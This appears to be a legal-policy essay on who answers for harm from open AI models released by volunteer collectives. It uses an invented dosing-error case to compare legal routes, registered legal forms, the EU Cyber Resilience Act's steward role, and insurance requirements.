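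Regulators and app stores can also put pressure on businesses that use the model. Software that calculates doses for patients may count as a medical device, and American and European authorities can then require the business to withdraw it if it is dangerous. Apple's App Store rules are stricter, allowing drug-dose calculators only from organisations such as hospitals, universities and drug manufacturers, or with approval from a medical regulator. Apple could remove an ordinary software firm's calculator within days if it lacks that approval.

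Acting on businesses that use the model interferes least with lawful users, because people who use the same model to summarise letters can carry on. But it reaches only the businesses that somebody has identified. A host's download counter may record a million downloads but not which of them ended up in medical apps.

### Are private companies becoming the regulators?

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes payment companies as "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish. These unelected companies have reason to drop a controversial customer even when the content is lawful, and the volunteer whose model disappears may never learn who objected. In the Civitai case, a parody of a president and a pornographic model of a private person were treated the same.

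This is a serious objection to using payment companies, particularly when they decide what a whole site may carry. It applies less to hosts that give reasons and let users appeal, as the Digital Services Act requires of larger platforms, and hardly at all to an integrator, which is only deciding what to put in its own product. Waiting for a court can also prolong the harm. People on Civitai were using women's likenesses for pornography without the women's consent, and a lawsuit against each anonymous creator would have taken years.

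The concern will grow if fewer companies control more of the supply chain. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, as its chief executive, Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). He promised that the site, which has more than 3 million models, would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The companies still aim to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). A collective in a dispute with the combined company would then be at odds with both its host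 and the maker of its GPUs.

### Ranking the routes for the patient

Suppose A refuses to help, B and C remain anonymous, and the firm is still selling its app. The patient wants compensation and to prevent further injuries.

| Rank (invented example) | Legal basis | Likely speed | Effect | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The firm | Negligence or product claim, medical-device rules | Days to change the app, months or years for compensation | Stops the wrong doses, may pay the full loss | App users lose one feature for a while |
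| 2. The host | Its own rules or a court order | Days if it agrees | Stops new downloads of the official copy | Everyone else loses that version |
| 3. The donation service | Its own terms or a court order | Days to suspend the account, months to collect money | Up to $180,000 | The group loses its funding |
| 4. The GPU supplier and donors | The supplier's terms, or proof of knowing help | Days to end a rental | None on the released model | May delay a corrected version |

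The patient's expert should download the official file and record its hash before anyone asks the host to remove it, because the case may depend on testing that file. The host would also do better to block only the faulty version and leave the page up with a warning, because businesses that already use the model may look there for a correction.

If the firm is bankrupt and uninsured, the donation service becomes the best source of money. The patient may not be able to freeze the account immediately, because California generally allows creditors to seize property before judgment only in contract cases. There is an exception for defendants who live outside the state, but the patient doesn't know where B lives. English courts can freeze assets in an injury case if there is a real risk that the defendant will hide them, but the claimant normally has to promise to pay for any loss the order wrongly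 causes.

The GPU supplier comes last because the training is over. If A later agrees to fix the model, the group will need those GPUs to train the corrected version.

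## Giving a collective a legal body that can answer for it

The patient's lawyers would have had much less to investigate if the invented collective had registered a legal body before releasing its model. A registered body has a name, an address for court papers and its own bank account. Unlike partners, its members do not normally owe its debts. This can help both volunteers and claimants, but the patient gains little if the body has no money.

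### The available forms

A collective can choose among at least five forms. The table gives the steps and costs in Germany for the association and the foundation, and in California for the nonprofit company, though the example organizations may have registered elsewhere. A fiscal host is an existing nonprofit that holds money and signs contracts for projects without their own legal body.

| Form | Steps | Typical cost | Who receives court papers | Are members shielded? | Assets behind it | Example |
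|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered association | Seven founders sign the articles and elect a board, a notary certifies the application, a court registers it | Under €200 | Any board member | Yes | Dues and donations | LAION |
| Nonprofit company | File articles, appoint directors, adopt bylaws, apply for tax exemption | $30 to file, $275 or $600 for the federal tax application | Its registered agent | Yes | Donations and grants | EleutherAI Institute |
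| Foundation | Founders commit assets in a deed, a state authority recognises it | An endowment, often €50,000 or more | Its board | It has no members | The endowment and donations | The Document Foundation |
| Project under a fiscal host | Sign an agreement with the host | Often 5–10% of donations | The host | Usually | Depends on the agreement | RWKV, at the Linux Foundation |
| Wyoming decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association | At least 100 members agree to form it and adopt rules | Mostly lawyers' fees | Its appointed agent or an administrator | Yes | Its treasury | Uniswap's DUNI |

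The shield covers only the group's debts. If B carelessly put wrong doses into the training data, B could still be personally liable, whichever form the group had chosen.

A registered association is cheap and suits volunteers who want to keep voting on decisions. The public register lists the board members, so at least a few people have to give their legal names. A nonprofit company needs only directors, which makes it quicker to run, but contributors have no vote unless the bylaws give them one.

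A foundation is harder to set up because it needs money from the start. In 2011, the volunteers behind the office software LibreOffice asked the public for €50,000 to endow The Document Foundation and raised it in eight days. So a popular volunteer project can meet an asset requirement, though an unknown AI collective probably couldn't.

A fiscal host lets a project start within weeks and leaves the accounts and tax filings to people who know how to do them. The assets a claimant can reach depend on the arrangement. Many Linux Foundation projects are separate "series" of a Delaware company called LF Projects, and Delaware law can confine a claim to the assets of one series. A project also depends on its host staying open. When the Open Collective Foundation, an American fiscal host, announced in 2024 that it was closing, hundreds of groups had to move their money elsewhere.

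In 2024, Wyoming created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) for groups that govern themselves by token votes, and other states have since copied it. Wyoming had let decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as limited liability companies since 2021, but a company with listed owners is poorly suited to a group whose tokens strangers trade every day. A DUNA is legally separate from its members. It can earn money and pay people reasonably for their work, but it cannot pay dividends.

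Holders of Uniswap's governance token voted in 2025 to adopt this form, the DUNA, for their trading platform, and set aside about $16.5 million in tokens for past taxes and legal defence. Few AI collectives could afford that. The invented collective couldn't use the form in any case, because it has forty people and a DUNA needs at least a hundred. Claimants also have reason to be a little wary of DUNAs, which can exist without registering and apparently need not name an agent to receive court papers. No court appears to have decided whether a DUNA's liability shield will hold in other states.

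### Moving the project into the new body

Registration achieves little if the project stays in its members' personal accounts. The new body should control the account that publishes the weights, the repository, the domain name, the signing keys and the donation account, and at least two people should have access to each. A court could then order the body to publish a correction even if the member who once controlled the accounts had left. The body should also keep a record of who approved each release and what the tests showed.

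The EleutherAI Institute's employees still share a Discord server with volunteers. If a volunteer there uploaded a harmful model from a personal account, a claimant would have to prove that it was the institute's release.

The group should do all this before its first release, because registering later does not protect members from liability for what they have already done.

### The steward under the Cyber Resilience Act

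The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market, gives some of these bodies legal duties. Most of the rules apply to manufacturers, but the Act also created a role with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps that software viable. It may do this by hosting the code, managing the project or steering its development.

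OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* lists the Eclipse Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as very probable stewards. Like LAION, KDE e.V. is a German registered association, so the role is not limited to large American foundations.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lists a steward's three main duties in a guide. The steward must adopt a security policy that encourages developers to write secure software and handle vulnerabilities properly. It must cooperate with the national authorities that supervise products, and give them the policy if they request it and state their reasons. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents affecting the development systems it provides.

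An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened the platform for these reports on 11 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Linux Foundation treats that day as the start of stewards' reporting duty. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

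How much a steward has to report depends on what it does for the project. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), released for consultation in March, distinguishes three levels of support.

| What the steward provides | Policy and cooperation | Severe incidents | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
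| Branding, events, collection of donations | Required | No report | No report |
| Also the repositories or other development systems | Required | Report | No report |
| Also developers, or management of releases | Required | Report | Report |

An authority can order a steward to correct a breach but cannot fine it. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, a Linux Foundation survey report (Lawson, 2026), contrasts this with the maximum fine for manufacturers, which is the higher of €15 million and 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The exemption makes the role much less frightening for a volunteer board, but it also leaves an authority with few ways to pressure a steward that ignores it.

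### Why individuals fall outside

Only a legal person can be a steward, so three friends who maintain a free program in their own names have none of these duties. In an example from the draft guidance, a developer publishes free software with a donation link, and three companies build it into their products. The developer has no duties under the Act, while the companies must check the software's security before using it. This division is sensible when the companies earn the money.

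Forty people who have no steward's duties as an informal group may acquire three by registering, which gives them an odd incentive to stay informal. They would usually still be better off registering, because the duties are modest and a partner in an unregistered business could lose a house. Registration is even more attractive if they sell something. An individual who charges for a program becomes its manufacturer and can face the large fines. Under the draft guidance, a nonprofit that uses all its earnings for nonprofit aims does not become a manufacturer, even if it earns money from search engines, as one browser maker does in the Commission's examples.

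The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but national authorities will probably follow it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the people or bodies responsible for free software are those that publish it and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Contributors who supply code but do not control releases, plans or governance are not responsible. The draft guidance added that permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible.

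A, B and C, but not the twenty-five occasional contributors, would be responsible for the invented model if these rules covered it. The status of the twelve voting members is less clear, because they can't publish anything but do take part in governance. As long as nobody charges for the model, their status makes no practical difference, because individuals who publish free software have no duties.

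Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, objects that the Act assumes a steward imposes policies on a project. In practice, many projects write their own security policies, while the steward coordinates and provides the servers. Such a steward may have to answer for a policy it cannot enforce. The problem would be worse for an AI collective whose maintainers joined a foundation mainly to use its bank account.

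### How the Linux Foundation does it

The Linux Foundation does most of the work for its projects. According to LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects*, written for its energy software, the legal entities that host the projects act as their stewards. These entities register on the EU platform, track the deadlines and file the reports.

Each project must record whether its software is ultimately intended for commercial activities, and add a short statement to its public security page naming the steward and explaining how to report a problem. If the maintainers learn that someone is exploiting a vulnerability or has compromised their release process, they must tell the steward immediately while they work on a fix.

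This seems a good model for volunteers because they can write software without learning EU law. But it still depends on the maintainers telling the steward about attacks promptly, since a 24-hour deadline is of limited use if the only person who knows about an attack waits a week to report it.

Few people know these rules well. Lawson surveyed 843 people in early 2026 and found that 66% were "not familiar at all" or only "slightly familiar" with the Act, up from 62% a year earlier. Developers in general may know even less, because the survey recruited people through Linux Foundation subscribers, partner communities and social media. Of the respondents who had some familiarity with the Act, 54% did not understand the difference between a manufacturer and a steward.

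### Are model weights software?

Under the Act, only the computer code in an electronic system counts as software, and weights are not obviously computer code. The Commission explains in the draft guidance that computer code can be instructions that a processor executes directly or instructions in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program reads and uses in its calculations, like the figures in a spreadsheet.

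BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* takes a broader view, counting as software every piece of code that lets someone give orders to a computer. The narrower reading fits the text better. Weights determine what a language model writes far more than the short program that loads them, which shows that they are important, but the definition depends on whether they are code.

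A model release usually includes some ordinary software, such as scripts for loading and running the model. Some file formats can also hold executable instructions alongside the weights. CMS's *AI in every product* reports that researchers found around 100 models on a large repository that ran malicious code when loaded. A regulator could act on that code without deciding how to classify the weights.

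Even if weights count as software, the steward role covers only free software whose source code is openly shared. As with the Product Liability Directive, it is unclear whether a model released without its training code and data would qualify. A licence that forbids certain uses, like BLOOM's, could also disqualify a model.

A business that builds a model into its product is in a clearer position. CMS considers the business the product's manufacturer whether it uses a commercial service or an open model, and treats fine-tuning as a strong sign that it has substantially modified an existing product. The invented firm may be an exception, because the Act does not apply to products under the EU's medical-device regulation, which probably covers an app that calculates doses.

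Orrick notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. Even a clear answer on weights would not help the patient much, because the Cyber Resilience Act is about security. A wrong dose that the model learned from a carelessly compiled table probably does not count as a vulnerability in the way that a hidden back door open to attackers would.

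### A steward for AI models

A lawmaker could avoid these arguments by creating a separate steward role for open models, with duties that cover dangerous errors as well as attacks. Any legal person that gave sustained support to an open model and controlled its official releases would qualify. The three existing duties would need some changes:

- The steward would publish a contact address and a policy for handling reports of dangerous output. It would keep the hash, the approval record and the test results of every official release.
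- It would give those records to a regulator on a reasoned request.
- It would report a death or serious injury when there was credible evidence that an official release had contributed to it.

The last duty would fill a gap, because the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents only for models with systemic risk, and hardly any collective has trained one. The records would also save a claimant much of the work of finding out who controlled a release.

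Errors in a model are harder to define than security holes, though. If people ask a model a million questions about doses and it gets 0.1% of them wrong, it will give 1,000 wrong doses. A duty to report every one would overwhelm the volunteers and the regulator. A duty to report only after an injury, or after several reports of the same dangerous error, would be manageable.

Corrections are also less effective. A business can often replace a faulty software library within hours, but retraining a model may take weeks, and the new version may give worse answers to other questions. People who have fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat their work. A steward should therefore have to publish a warning quickly, without waiting for a corrected model. It should answer only for official releases, since it can't monitor thousands of altered copies.

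With these limits, the role looks worth trying. It would take a small association perhaps a few days of work a year, and a regulator would have someone to write to. The main uncertainty is whether anyone would read the reports, given how few staff the EU's AI Office has.

### Shells without money

A group could register an association, keep $500 in its account and release a dangerous model. Anyone it injured would know where to send court papers but could collect almost nothing, and the members would be better protected than if they had never registered. Courts can disregard an association that its members use as a front, but one that keeps honest accounts is not a front just because it has little money.

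A lawmaker could require the body to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance in return for the shield. Assets are the weaker option because a sum that volunteers can afford won't pay for a serious injury. A $50,000 minimum would cover about 3% of the patient's loss. Insurance can cover much more because many groups pay premiums and few have a claim in any given year.

Insurance may be hard to buy, however. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If no insurer will cover open models, a strict insurance requirement would prevent collectives from registering. California has a more flexible rule for unpaid directors and executive officers of charitable corporations. They are not personally liable for ordinary negligence in that role if insurance covers the damage, or if they and the board made all reasonable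 efforts to get insurance, provided they also meet certain other conditions. A similar rule would suit the members of an AI collective.

The shield could also depend on how the group behaves. COALA, a group of lawyers and researchers who work on blockchain law, published a model law for DAOs in 2021. Under it, if a DAO refuses to obey a judgment, the members who voted against complying owe the money in proportion to their share of the votes. If a DAO of fifteen members with equal votes owed $1.5 million and nine voted not to pay, each of the nine would owe $100,000 and the other six nothing.

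When a collective breaks a rule, only the members who made the decision or neglected the task that led to the breach should lose their protection from personal liability. Removing everyone's protection would be less fair, because a volunteer who checks translations has no way of knowing whether the treasurer renewed the insurance.

### Reluctant hosts

Foundations and universities might stop helping volunteer projects if stewards have legal duties. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that the final guidance did not exempt organizations that give only incidental support. A university that lends a collective a server, for example, might worry that it has become responsible for the project's security.

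The draft guidance is somewhat reassuring because it does not treat a foundation as the steward of a project that it hosts without supporting it systematically or ensuring its viability. The Act's recitals also say that merely hosting software on an open repository does not place it on the market. A steward can end its role by ending its support, and OpenSSF advises it to tell the project clearly when it does. Leaving this way protects the host but may leave nobody to answer for the model, so a law on model stewards should require a few months' notice.

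Evidence that the rules deter volunteers is limited. Of 109 non-commercial developers in Lawson's survey, 61% did not know whether the Act affected them, but 58% planned to keep contributing as usual. About the same proportion said clear guidance on their status would reassure them. Among the 28 stewards who answered, half wanted financial support and 39% wanted legal help, but the sample is small enough that these figures are only a rough guide.

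Businesses that use the models could pay for some of this. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), a German computing society, reports that about 73% of German companies use open-source components but only around half of those help develop them. A fee from business users would let a steward buy insurance and pay someone to answer reports, while the model stayed free for everyone else.

### Groups that will not register

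Careful groups should have a suitable legal form, because most collectives are not trying to hide from a court. But the people most likely to release a model for fraud or sexual abuse are the least likely to give a registrar their names, so a steward role cannot replace criminal law or action by hosts.

Many harmless groups will not register either. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* points out that most open-source projects have no company or foundation behind them. Compulsory registration would turn a student who uploads an experiment into an offender, so lawmakers would do better to offer incentives to register. For example, the gross negligence standard that Choi proposes for open-source developers could apply only to people who work through a body with an address, records and insurance. Integrators might also prefer models with a steward, because they would know whom to ask about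 a defect.

### The invented collective, registered

Suppose the fifteen people who govern the invented collective had set up a California nonprofit corporation a year before the release and moved the donations and all the accounts into it. The patient's loss is still $1.5 million. The table shows the case where the firm is bankrupt and uninsured, the group is liable for the whole loss, and any policy covers the claim. It leaves out the insurance premium.

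| Legal position (invented example) | Who the patient sues | Group money and insurance | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered nonprofit association | The group by name, and A | $180,000, in B's account | $1.32 million |
| Unregistered partnership of fifteen | The group and every partner the patient can find | $180,000, in B's account | $1.32 million, which each partner owes |
| Corporation without insurance | The corporation | $180,000, in its own account | $1.32 million |
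| Corporation with $1 million of insurance | The corporation | $1.18 million | $320,000 |

Registration without insurance makes the $180,000 easier to collect but does not increase it. It can also leave the patient worse off than a partnership would. If A had $300,000 in savings, the patient could have collected $480,000 from the partnership and A together, but can now collect only $180,000 unless A was personally careless. A lawmaker who offers limited liability without requiring insurance moves that loss from A to the patient.

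The insured corporation is better for nearly everyone. The patient recovers about 79% of the loss without identifying B or C, and the twelve voting members do not risk losing their homes. The patient could still sue B for the remaining $320,000, but the Volunteer Protection Act might protect B if B was unpaid and merely careless.

A correction would also be easier to get. The corporation controls the account that publishes the model, so a court could order it to post a warning and a corrected version, and could punish directors who refused. B and C could keep using pseudonyms in public as long as they were not directors or officers. But the corporation would need to know their legal names, because it would have trouble justifying to a court why it had let people it could not identify publish in its name.
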